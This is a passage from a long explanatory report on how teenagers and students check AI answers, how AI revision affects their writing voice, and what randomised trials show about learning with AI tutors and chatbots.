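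| Fan and Chang | 639 undergraduates | Find errors in an AI-written report | 54% |
| *VArsity* | 30 engineering students | Find errors in a ChatGPT solution | 56% |

The studies differ in subject, difficulty and scoring, so the gaps between rows are only a rough guide. But the rate is lowest where people were busy with another task and errors could appear anywhere. Teenagers doing homework are in the same position, and nobody has told them that the essay they are reading contains a mistake.

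Prior knowledge matters in most of these studies. Some of Li's participants checked a reply only if it clashed with what they knew, which protects experts but does little for beginners. Others were new to the subject, so they assumed the chatbot knew better. When the chatbot was wrong, performance on the practice problems also dropped more among people with less prior knowledge. People who trusted it less reported more errors. Li suggests that students use such chatbots for revision, not when they are first learning a concept. The Greek teenagers worked out roughly the same rule for themselves.

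Teenagers could do worse than these adults. They know less and have had less practice in weighing sources, and most of the adults had either chosen to study the subject or volunteered for the research. Teenagers could also do better, because school topics are better covered and they often have a textbook with the right answer to hand. Research on age is also mixed. Ozturk and colleagues cite one study in which older children were less likely than younger ones to treat machines as human but more likely to believe the information they gave. In another, schoolchildren were more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults were, and their scepticism increased with age.

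### Warnings, reminders and links

Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. In interviews, 21 of the Greek students said they were unsure about ChatGPT's accuracy, and all 21 had read this warning. Twenty of them thought it probably referred to calculations rather than the errors they were worried about. A warning that mentioned invented dates and sources might have worked better.

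*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in Tokyo that tested a more prominent warning. In it, 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 practised systems of linear equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some pupils saw a message three times saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The rest were told only to read his messages carefully. Maddox never made a mistake in either group, because the researchers had written all his hints in advance.

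Pupils who had seen the warning asked for more hints, 1.09 per step against 0.75, but their error rate and time per step did not differ reliably from the other group's. The researchers suggest that the warning made pupils more reflective or more aware of their own uncertainty. However, all the extra hints came from Maddox. If he had been wrong, pupils would have been asking the same unreliable source again, like a student who asks a chatbot whether it is sure. The experiment shows that a short message can change what 12-year-olds do, but it included no errors, so it can't show whether they would catch one.

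Asking for something specific, as the three short questions in Ren's experiment did, seems to work better than a general caution. The chatbot's wording may matter too. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, note that most public chatbots sound confident by default even when they are wrong. Ozturk and colleagues cite research by Li in which learners adopted wrong answers less often when the chatbot expressed uncertainty.

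Links to sources help people who follow them, though not every time. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), whose participants were not teenagers, people who checked the sources when ChatGPT was wrong ended up with the right answer seven times and with ChatGPT's wrong answer four times. Checking therefore failed in about a third of these cases, though the numbers are small.

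### What students type when they are dissatisfied

Logs record what students did, so they avoid the problem of flattering answers in interviews. The clearest logs from young teenagers come from music lessons. In *MusicScaffold*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed two middle school classes, 60 pupils aged 12 to 14, through four weekly half-hour sessions with Suno and Udio, which turn a typed description into a finished song. The researchers recorded every response pupils made when they disliked a result. In 81.3% of cases pupils generated another version without changing anything, and in 13.8% they switched to a different template. Only 1.3% of responses were strategic changes, such as asking for a violin or a different tempo.

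These pupils noticed that the music was wrong for them but couldn't say how. In a questionnaire, 83% agreed that they wanted the music to be richer but didn't know what else to adjust. One wanted a warmer melody but could think of nothing to change except the speed. A student who senses that a paragraph about Franklin is weak, and knows too little to say why, may well regenerate it too. But regenerating is a more reasonable response to a dull tune than to a doubtful fact, because a song can't be false and nothing is lost by trying again, while a new answer to a factual question may be wrong in a different way.

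A second study, with 270 pupils at one school, suggests that the tool accounts for much of this behaviour. Pupils with the ordinary song generators regenerated without changes 76.7% of the time and refined their description 2.2%. Others used a version that broke a request like "make it exciting" into key, tempo and instruments and explained each one. Those pupils changed their description 51.1% of the time and regenerated 28.9%. Pupils given fixed sliders without explanations mostly switched templates instead. One said that the labels meant nothing to them, so they picked at random. Hu's team designed the tool that did best, and nobody has yet tried the same comparison with essays or history questions.

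Older teenagers can write good prompts without much help. Halmstad University's *Thoughtful choices when upper-secondary school students use AI in their schoolwork* (2025) reports that Swedish students gave ChatGPT plenty of context, such as their school level and the subject, whether or not they knew much about AI. Giving context improves the answer but does not help students judge it.

Students may also ask the AI to judge its own work. Fan and Chang gave one group of undergraduates an AI draft in each of four rounds of report writing and told them to evaluate and improve it themselves. On average, 28% of these students' prompts asked the AI to make the judgement for them, along the lines of "what is wrong with this paragraph" or "just fix it for me". The share was higher among students who had said beforehand that they tended to depend on AI. If a teacher sets "check the chatbot's answer"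 as homework, students will probably ask the chatbot to do some of the checking.

Accuracy is only one of the things students look for. Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, asked 44 American university students, mostly master's students, to justify each AI suggestion they accepted or adapted. Their reasons fell into eight groups, including completeness, fit with the assignment, practicality and creativity. So a student can examine an answer closely, reject half of it as off topic and still miss a false date.

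### Confidence and performance

No test has shown how well the 47% of British pupils who felt confident about identifying accurate AI information can do it, but among older students confidence is a poor guide to performance. In Fan and Chang's experiment, students' satisfaction with their own work had almost no correlation with how many planted errors they caught (0.015, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Students who rated themselves as good at monitoring their own thinking did not catch more errors either. The researchers did not ask students to guess how many errors they had found, so students might have known that they were missing some.

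Ren asked undergraduates how far ChatGPT had influenced their answers and compared their replies with what they had done. The replies were more accurate among students who had answered the three questions first (0.59 against 0.41 on Ren's index). Some of Ren's other figures are inconsistent, so the same caution applies here.

After the chatbot-building workshops, Ozturk's middle and high school students rated their own awareness of AI errors higher than before. Their awareness may well have risen, but the survey measured only their opinion of it, so it does not show that the workshops made them better at noticing errors.

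Confidence in the tool is a separate matter, and it can be justified. Of 52 physics students in *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 79% thought that AI chatbots solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, and they are probably right, given how much the models have improved. Only 54% thought that chatbots could accurately find mistakes in a student's work. The statistics exam supports this distinction between solving problems and finding mistakes.

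### When errors become rare

If checking is worthwhile only when the errors it is likely to catch justify the effort, a student who stops checking a tool that is nearly always right has made a good decision, like someone who stops redoing a calculator's sums by hand.

When errors are rare, students also get less practice at catching them. Suppose a student checks 40 AI answers in a school year and finds half of the errors she meets. If one answer in ten contains an error, she will catch about two, and her chance of catching none all year is about one in eight. If one in fifty does, her chance of catching none is about two in three. A student who checks all year and catches nothing may conclude that checking is a waste of time. Several of the European teenagers began to check only after a wrong maths answer had surprised them, and fewer students will have that experience with a more accurate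 tool.

The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. The institute's testers found that Google's features usually got the general context right and the specifics wrong, such as the number of cases in a disease outbreak. Readers have less reason to doubt an answer that is wrong in one detail than one that is wrong throughout.

But an average error rate hides large differences, such as the one between settled facts and recent news, and students can use these differences to decide what to check. A student could spend a few minutes checking only figures, quotations, anything recent and anything that rests on an assumption in her own question, where she is most likely to find errors. To do that she has to know where errors are most common, and the Greek students who thought ChatGPT's warning was about sums would have checked the wrong things.

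Practice on planted errors could replace some of the practice students lose as AI tools improve. In Fan and Chang's study, undergraduates who had spent four rounds judging whole AI drafts caught 61% of the errors, compared with 51% to 53% in the other groups, though they still missed nearly four in ten. Accepting or rejecting the AI's edits one at a time did not produce this gain. The improvement came from judging a complete text that might be wrong anywhere, which is closer to what students face when they get an essay from a chatbot.

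## What happens to a student's own voice in writing

A student who corrects every error in a chatbot's essay can still hand in something that doesn't sound like her and defends a view she doesn't hold. Researchers study this by comparing texts written with and without AI, asking writers how much a text feels like their own, testing what they remember of it, and recording them as they write. Most participants have been university students or other adults, so the evidence on teenagers is limited.

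### Essays that grow alike

Students who put the same question to the same chatbot would probably get similar essays. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how similar essays become when AI revises them. They took 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college from a public collection and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini revise each one in three ways. It was asked to improve the essay, to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, or to rewrite the essay freely. GPT-5 then scored every version.

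Average quality rose from 2.69 on a six-point scale to between 4.23 and 4.74, but the essays also became more alike. The weakest third of the originals averaged 2.09 out of five for how well their ideas connected, and the strongest third averaged 3.49. After the plain request to improve, the two groups averaged 4.07 and 4.12, so a teacher could no longer tell from the essays who needed help with linking ideas. The 34 essays with the most original structure fell from 2.86 to 2.05 on that measure, while the 505 least original rose from 1.00 to 1.72.

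The revised essays varied more than the originals in how many viewpoints they covered. Their depth of argument became more uniform after the plain request and more varied after the request for counterarguments, so a student's instructions affect the result.

No students took part in the revising, and they might have rejected many of the changes. The scoring is also a weakness. Inoshita and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour AI-written text, and a judge that gives nearly any fluent essay about four points would make the essays look more alike than they are.

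Students' essays do not necessarily become more alike when they use AI themselves. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, undergraduates with access to AI put much more AI-generated text into their essays and scored 8% higher for quality. The average similarity between essays was 0.788 out of a maximum of 1 in the group without AI, and differed by only 0.003 in the group with it. This is probably because few students with access had ChatGPT write most of the essay.

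For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 American adults to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. People who had it write 40% or more of the text produced essays that were similar in meaning to one another and unlike any written by the group without AI. Those who used it for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as those written without AI.

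Changes in ordinary coursework are harder to see. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mak and Walasek's analysis of eight words associated with ChatGPT, including "delve" and "pivotal". These words became much more common in student reports between 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025, possibly because students were trying to hide their AI use. If so, vocabulary is a poor measure of voice, since a student can delete "delve" without changing anything else.

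An essay written with AI may well be better than what the student would have written alone, and its similarity to other students' essays is noticeable only to someone who reads them all. Inoshita and colleagues cite a comparison by Moon and colleagues of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) mentions Doshi and Hauser's similar finding that, in creative work, AI help widened the range of ideas an individual had but narrowed the range across the group.

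### Corrections that change the argument

Many students would say they keep their voice because they write the draft themselves and only have AI tidy it. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their drafts after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models and compared their revisions with the students'.

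The students made small changes that went in different directions, while the models made much larger changes that all pulled the essays the same way. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. One student had ended by saying that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku removed the student's hesitation by dropping "perhaps", and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. All three models were their makers' smaller ones, and stronger models may follow such an instruction more closely.

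In the happiness trial, adults who relied heavily on the chatbot also took a neutral position 69% more often than those who wrote alone. They chose to rely on it heavily, though, so some may have had no strong opinion to begin with.

*Harnessing AI in Secondary Education to Enhance Writing Competence* (Elstad and Eriksen, 2024) includes a Norwegian tenth-grader's essay on how Norway treated the Sami, an indigenous people, along with ChatGPT's reply to a request to divide it into paragraphs and give each a topic sentence. The pupil had written that children at boarding schools could be beaten for speaking Sami, which ChatGPT changed to "repressive educational strategies". It also replaced the pupil's remark about finding it normal to hear other languages with a comment of its own on the Sami's resilience.

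Elstad and Eriksen regard this as concrete feedback that the pupil can use while keeping ownership of the text. That is true if the pupil takes only the paragraph breaks. A pupil who pastes in the new sentences loses the mention of the beatings, which was the best evidence in the essay.

### Whether the text feels like theirs

In the happiness trial, heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote alone rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied with the result. A student who notices that an essay doesn't sound like her may therefore still be satisfied with it and hand it in.

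Feelings about a text are easier to interpret when researchers know how the writer produced it. Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, had 77 American college students write an essay on automation, using a prompt from a college entrance exam. The students could use a built-in version of ChatGPT, and the software logged every question, keystroke and paste. Twenty students asked ChatGPT for a whole essay, 15 handed in text that came entirely from it, and six never used it.

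Students who mostly had ChatGPT write for them felt less ownership of their essays than those who used it mainly for ideas, mainly for feedback or not at all. The last three groups didn't differ reliably, which Jelson and colleagues find worrying. They have some reason to, since a student who asks ChatGPT what to think and then writes up the reply may feel that the essay is entirely hers. By contrast, a university student interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) said, "Writing itself is how I clarify my argument."

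The logs also recorded some habits that a questionnaire would miss. Seven students asked only for ideas or information, then pasted sentences from the reply into their essays. Another told ChatGPT that its revisions were good but that the original paragraph had "more of a human touch", and asked it to restore that quality instead of rewriting the paragraph themselves.

Even with a complete log, the software counts every word as the student's if she reads ChatGPT's paragraph and retypes it in her own words. So the recordings can't show how often students reword answers, which 31% of teenage AI users say they do.

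Small choices can make people feel more ownership of their writing. Jelson and colleagues cite research by Joshi and Vogel in which people felt an essay was more their own when they gave the chatbot longer, more detailed instructions. According to *It's OK Because*, being able to accept, reject or edit the AI's suggestions has a similar effect. Someone who rejects four suggestions and rewrites the fifth has done some of an author's work. But feeling more ownership after writing a longer prompt doesn't reliably show that a student could defend the argument.

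In the closest study of teenagers, Levine and colleagues recorded the screens of upper secondary students as they wrote arguments with ChatGPT. According to Elstad and Eriksen's summary, the students mostly asked for ideas while planning and drafting, developed these into their own positions, and used ChatGPT like a grammar checker at the end. Comparing their writing with ChatGPT's helped them recognise their own style, so a bland AI paragraph may be useful to a student who has already written her own.

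### What writers remember of their essays

People usually remember something of a text they have worked on. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the best-known study of AI and essay writing. They recruited 54 adults aged 18 to 39 from universities around Boston and split them into three groups of 18, one using only ChatGPT, one using a search engine without AI answers, and one using no tools. Over four months, everyone wrote three 20-minute essays on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity.

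After the first essay, the researchers asked the writers to quote a sentence from it. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of 18 could not, and the other three got it wrong. Only two people in each of the other groups had trouble quoting. Half of the ChatGPT group felt the essay was fully theirs, compared with 16 of the 18 who had no tools.

The gap in memory shrank once people knew they would be asked to quote their essays. After the second essay, four ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly, compared with two in each of the other groups. After the third, six failed, compared with two. The ChatGPT users could apparently have remembered their sentences all along but had no reason to. In the experiments on checking, people also did more when something prompted them.

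Using scalp electrodes, the researchers estimated how strongly activity at one point influenced activity at another. The links were weakest in the ChatGPT group, and this result made headlines. In an optional fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions and wrote again on an earlier topic. Those who switched from no tools to ChatGPT remembered their essays well and showed stronger links than the ChatGPT group had in earlier sessions. Kosmyna told Education Week that timing could therefore be very important, and that it may help to think first and use AI afterwards.

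Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, a critique of the study, estimate that a reliable test of this design would have needed about 159 people. They also object that the study's correction for running up to 1,000 statistical tests is unclear, since some of those tests will look significant by chance. A "significant connection" in the study meant only that one group's link was stronger than another's, so a group with fewer significant connections didn't necessarily have less brain activity. In the fourth session, everyone wrote about a familiar topic, which may have made the task easier whatever tool they used. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reports scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment.

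Stanković and colleagues doubt that quoting one sentence is a good measure of learning. The interviewers also asked people to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report how well they did. Still, the gap in quoting was so large, 15 people against two, that chance is an unlikely explanation. People can't quote sentences they pasted, just as they couldn't quote a classmate's essay, so the result is best treated as evidence about authorship. It is weak evidence on whether AI harms memory in general.

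No comparable study has followed teenagers writing essays. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) recorded the brain activity of high school students, but they were answering quiz questions, the headset covered little beyond the front of the head, and one of the signals may have come from handwriting movements. There is better evidence on memory. Rogers describes an experiment in which 14- and 15-year-olds who made their own notes on a text remembered it better than those who relied on a chatbot.

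### Steroids, or a first draft

Some teachers and researchers, including Kuhnke and colleagues, think pupils can start from an AI text and make it theirs through their choice of words, arguments and facts. Elstad and Eriksen answer that this is like taking anabolic steroids in sport, where the performance may be impressive but no longer shows what the person can do.

The comparison with steroids is too kind to a pupil who pastes in an essay, because an athlete on steroids still has to train and the pupil has skipped the training altogether. It is too harsh on lighter uses, some of which Elstad and Eriksen themselves recommend, such as asking a chatbot for objections to an essay the pupil has written. It also doesn't settle the case of a pupil who takes an AI text and reworks it. Elstad and Eriksen ask how much rewriting would be enough to justify leaving out the source, and find that Norway's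 national rules give no clear answer.

An example, invented for this purpose, shows what is at stake. A 15-year-old has to write a paragraph on whether her school should ban phones at lunch. She writes:

> I think we should be allowed our phones at lunch. My brother's school locked them up last year and he said the people with no friends just sat there. My friends have band on Tuesdays so I eat alone and text my cousin. Teachers say phones stop us talking but on Tuesdays nobody is going to talk to me anyway.

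She asks a chatbot to improve it and gets this:

> Smartphones can be distracting, but they also provide valuable social support. A complete ban at lunchtime may isolate vulnerable students. Research suggests that a balanced approach, such as phone-free areas, can encourage face-to-face interaction while respecting individual needs.

It doesn't sound like her, so she rewords it:

> Phones can be distracting, but they also help people feel connected. If you ban them at lunch, some kids could end up even more lonely. Studies show it's better to have a balance, like phone-free areas, so people still talk but you can text if you need to.

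| Version | Claim | Evidence | Phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own paragraph | Phones should be allowed | Her brother's school, her Tuesdays | Plain, first person, a bit blunt |
| AI revision | A compromise with phone-free areas | Unnamed research | Formal, nobody in particular speaking |
| Her rewording | The same compromise | Unnamed studies | Sounds like a 15-year-old |

The rewording has restored only the sound of her voice. She is now defending a compromise she never chose, with studies she can't name, so she is hardly the author of this version. A teacher or AI-detection software might well take it for her own work.

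The AI's revision introduced her to the idea of phone-free areas, and she could instead have gone back to her own paragraph and added, "Some people want phone-free tables. That's fine with me, as long as there's somewhere else I can sit on a Tuesday." She would then have taken an idea from the AI, decided what she thought of it and kept her own evidence. So Kuhnke and colleagues are right that editing can make a text the pupil's own, if the pupil edits the claim and the evidence as well as the words.

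Editing a chatbot's text to sound like her own is much easier for a student who has already written a paragraph herself. If she starts by asking the chatbot for an answer, she may not notice which details from her own life are missing. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which collects classroom practices from secondary schools, recommends having students write short paragraphs in class without help, as a sample of their natural voice. Students can then compare their edited text with these samples.

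### Writers who struggle with the language or the page

For some students, help with phrasing brings a text closer to what they mean. A pupil who moved countries last year may be able to argue subtly in her first language but only simply in the language of her school, so her teacher sees only the simple argument when she writes alone. If she works out the argument herself and a chatbot helps with the sentences, the phrasing is less her own, but the essay better reflects her thinking. That is probably worthwhile in history, but in a language lesson she is meant to practise writing the sentences herself.

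There is fairly good evidence that generative AI can improve students' writing. Inoshita and colleagues summarise a trial by Shi and colleagues with 150 Chinese university students, in which ChatGPT users got higher writing scores than a control group and a group using older essay-marking software. But the ChatGPT users' "ideal L2 writing self", their picture of the second-language writer they hoped to become, weakened. In a trial by Meyer and colleagues with 459 German secondary students, feedback from an early ChatGPT model improved students' revisions, and they were more motivated and felt better about the work. These students did their own revising, which may be why their motivation did not fall.

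Steiss and colleagues compared feedback from ChatGPT and trained people on 200 secondary school essays, and the trained people did better on four of five criteria. This difference matters less to a pupil who would otherwise get no feedback.

Using AI to make writing more fluent can also weaken the writer's voice. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that when a language model rewrote scientific abstracts, it weakened the traces of the writers' first languages. Most people ask for less than a full rewrite, so the effect on a pupil's essay is probably smaller. A pupil who loses marks for foreign-sounding sentences may welcome this, but another may feel that some of these traces were part of her way of speaking.

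Rogers cites a survey by Zhao and colleagues of neurodivergent students, including some with autism, ADHD or specific learning difficulties. The students said ChatGPT helped them by explaining complex topics, structuring their ideas, improving their choice of words and summarising material. The survey didn't measure whether their writing improved, but such help could protect a student's voice. For example, a dyslexic pupil who avoids words she can't spell could use her full spoken vocabulary if a tool corrected her spelling.

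The students with the most to gain also seem the most likely to rely too much on AI. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Picton and colleagues in which students who had enjoyed writing before they used AI tended to add their own thinking to its output, while those who struggled were more likely to use the text unchanged. Jelson and colleagues recorded college students and found that those with less confidence in their writing more often asked ChatGPT to write or revise sentences for them.

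One Swedish teacher, whose lessons Elstad and Eriksen describe, deals with this by controlling when her pupils can use AI. They write a text with the internet switched off, go online to get AI feedback on it, and then finish it offline. Struggling writers get comments that she would not have time to give everyone, and they still have to write the sentences themselves. Pupils doing homework would have to keep to that order on their own.

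## What controlled experiments show about learning with AI

The Swedish teacher whose pupils write offline before they consult AI may be right that this order helps them, but her lessons can't prove it because nobody taught a similar class that used AI first.

### Why researchers assign students at random

Comparing students who already use AI with students who don't gives a misleading picture of how AI affects learning. Students who struggle with maths or concentration use AI for schoolwork more often, so AI users might do worse in exams even if AI had no effect on them. Ambitious students may also be the first to try AI, which would make it look more helpful than it is. Researchers can correct for last year's grades, but not for habits or worries that nobody recorded.

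In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which students get the tool. With several hundred students, each group has roughly the same mix of struggling students, high achievers and those with private tutors. If the groups' scores then differ by more than chance would explain, the tool probably caused the difference.

A trial of learning also has to test students without AI, since a score earned with a chatbot's help measures the student and the chatbot together. The comparison group needs to spend its time on something similar. If one group gets a chatbot and an extra hour of maths while the other goes home, researchers can't tell whether the chatbot or the extra maths raised the scores.

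Researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are, to compare studies that used different tests. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student in the middle of her year group past about eight of every hundred classmates.

### A plain chatbot, a tutor and no AI in Turkish classrooms

The main trial with teenagers took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 (roughly ages 14 to 17) took part. The school already placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned about fifty whole classes to one of three conditions. They left honours classes out of the main analysis.

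Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's maths. The teacher first reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam in which every question closely resembled one of those problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, and independent graders marked the papers.

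Only the practice period differed between conditions. One group of classes had textbooks and notes but no devices. Another had laptops with a plain chat window running GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which was instructed to help the student with the problem. The last group used the same window with a tutor version of GPT-4, which had hidden instructions to ask for the student's own work first, give as little help as possible and never reveal the full solution. Teachers also gave the tutor the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

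One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked the plain chatbot for the answer would typically get the whole solution. The tutor would ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she said the slope was 2, it would point out that she could not read the slope directly from an equation in that form. (The slope is 2/3, and the line is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.)

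The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* gives the results for each condition. In the table, each AI group's score is the average score without AI plus the estimated effect of the tool.

| Condition | Students | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) | Exam compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 320 | 28.4 | 32.1 | |
| Plain chatbot | 242 | 42.1 | 26.7 | 17% lower |
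| Tutor with guardrails | 277 | 64.5 | 31.7 | No reliable difference |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Allowing for chance, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%.

The tutor raised practice scores by 127% but did not raise exam scores. Students who had used it scored 0.4 points below those with only textbooks, with a margin of error from about 9% worse to 7% better. The guardrails therefore removed the harm without adding any learning that the trial could detect. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* gives the practice gains of both AI groups and then reports that students who had used AI did up to 17% worse, which suggests that the tutor also did harm. Quoting the 127% as a gain in learning overstates the tutor's benefit.

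### What students asked, and what they thought they had learned

The most common message from students with the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", and all but a small fraction of their conversations included a request of that kind. Students with the tutor sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with the chatbot. Over the four sessions, they asked for help and offered their own attempts more often.

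The plain chatbot was often wrong, so it might have lowered exam scores by teaching students bad methods. To test this, Bastani and colleagues asked it the students' most common question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and got only the arithmetic wrong in 8%. Errors in method lowered students' practice scores but did not reliably lower their scores on the matching exam questions. Errors in arithmetic lowered practice scores about as much as errors in method, although a student who read the solution should have found them easier to correct. The researchers conclude that students were copying.

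Because p in the cost rule was close to one half and the practice marks counted, even a slow check of the chatbot's answers should have been worthwhile. Yet many students handed in what the chatbot gave them. Bastani and colleagues do not settle whether the students could not see the errors or were unwilling to make the effort. The students may also not have known how unreliable the tool was.

The trial may still be relevant even though current models would solve nearly all of these problems. If students lost practice because they copied, they would lose just as much practice with a chatbot that is always right. The data are inconclusive, because for problems on which the chatbot made no errors, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points instead of 5.4, and this smaller loss could be due to chance.

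Students in both AI groups misjudged their own learning. Those with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the tutor did no better than the textbook group but believed they had done significantly better. Teenagers who rely on their own impressions would probably misjudge whether a chatbot is helping them, much as students who reread a passage overestimate what they will remember.

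Teachers could make a similar mistake. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between weak and strong students in practice but not in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the weaker students were catching up.

Each exam came straight after the practice, so the trial measured what students learned in one session, not what they retained months later. Students also had to use the assigned chatbot, because the laptops opened nothing else and a teacher and a technician watched for students using other websites. At home, a student who wants an answer but gets a hint can look for it on another website.

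### Trials in which students learned more

Other trials found clear gains from AI, mostly where it taught a lesson or supported a teacher. In the best known, Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 university students in an introductory physics course at Harvard take one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in class, where they solved problems in groups. Half did the AI lesson first. As in Turkey, the instructors had written worked solutions into the tutor's instructions. Students learned more than twice as much from the AI lesson and typically finished it in 49 minutes, compared with an hour in class.

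This was a demanding comparison, because problem-solving classes usually teach better than lectures. But the trial covered two lessons, with a test straight after each, which is certainly too short to settle anything about long-term learning. Cognitive Resonance, a newsletter critical of AI in schools, dismisses it as too small to do so. The trial is also weak evidence about how a tired 15-year-old with an assignment due would fare, since its students had set aside the time to learn.

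In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of Google's AI tuned for teaching. When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, they received either a prewritten hint or a live chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote every message, and in others LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one.

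| Support after a wrong answer | Same question right at second attempt | First question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because the pupils answered that question without help. Supervised LearnLM clearly beat the hints. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, and the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Tutors found only five factual errors in the 3,617 drafts and sent 74.4% of them unchanged.

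This trial does not show how LearnLM would have done by itself, because tutors could edit its drafts. The most common reason for an edit, given in 44.3% of cases, was to keep the conversation from exasperating the pupil. One tutor described LearnLM asking a pupil to dig deeper into an answer she already had, and the pupil asking whether she could go. Without a person to intervene, some of those pupils would presumably have left. The design also ensured that pupils made an attempt before getting help, which a chatbot at home does not.

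In Nigeria, a World Bank team ran a six-week after-school programme in 2024 for students in their first year of senior secondary school. Twice a week, students practised English in pairs with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot while a teacher guided them. They scored 0.23 standard deviations (SD) higher in English than students who had lost the draw for places, and 0.31 SD higher on a wider test that included digital skills and knowledge of AI. Mishra (2025), in *The Rorschach Test of AI Research*, notes that many commentators took predictable sides for or against the study. The study's main weakness is that the comparison group had no after-school sessions, so part of the gain, perhaps most of it, may have come from the extra hours of English with a teacher.

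Google's later trial in Sierra Leone largely avoids this problem because AI replaced part of the ordinary teaching. Walker, Fesler and colleagues summarise it in their November 2026 review of experiments for Stanford University's AI Hub for Education. For eight weeks, teachers of 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their maths lessons. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set, and the class discussed the work. Their maths scores rose by 0.258 SD compared with those of pupils who had standard lessons, and pupils who were already good at maths gained more. Google was testing its own product.

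A far larger trial in the Stanford review found much less benefit. Oreopoulos and colleagues studied 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8, at 20 schools, who practised maths on a computer platform with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. The tutor slowed pupils down, so they completed fewer questions, and they did no better overall on a delayed test than pupils without it. Among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, those with the tutor did better on one practised item, but not on the broader measure.

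These results differ too much to have a single explanation, but teachers were more involved in the successful school trials. They ran the sessions in Nigeria and Sierra Leone and controlled every message in Britain.

### Speed against knowledge in everyday maths practice

Trials put students in situations researchers arrange. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) instead used records of ordinary study on the maths platform ALEKS, some of which the first section described. Their study was a quasi-experiment, with no random assignment. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems. This design is weaker than a trial because something other than AI might have changed for word problems alone.

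The differences by age are consistent with AI being the cause. High school students' time on word problems fell by 31%, compared with 9% in middle school and no detectable fall in grade 5, where children have less freedom to use chatbots. High school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems before ChatGPT, so the fall doesn't continue an older trend.

The evidence on knowledge is a 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer to a word problem. It comes from a different group, who gave 6,698 answers in supervised tests that American colleges use to place students in maths courses, so it doesn't show what the high school students on the platform remembered. The platform picked these questions at random instead of matching them to the student. If 60% of students would once have got a question right, a 25% fall in the odds would bring that down to about 53%. The margin of error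 is wide, from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall.

In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% relative to graph problems, the opposite of the supervised result. Students using AI during the unsupervised tests would explain both results, whereas a change in the curriculum or a weaker intake of students could explain only the worse results under supervision. Still, Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who had used AI while studying, and several of them work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

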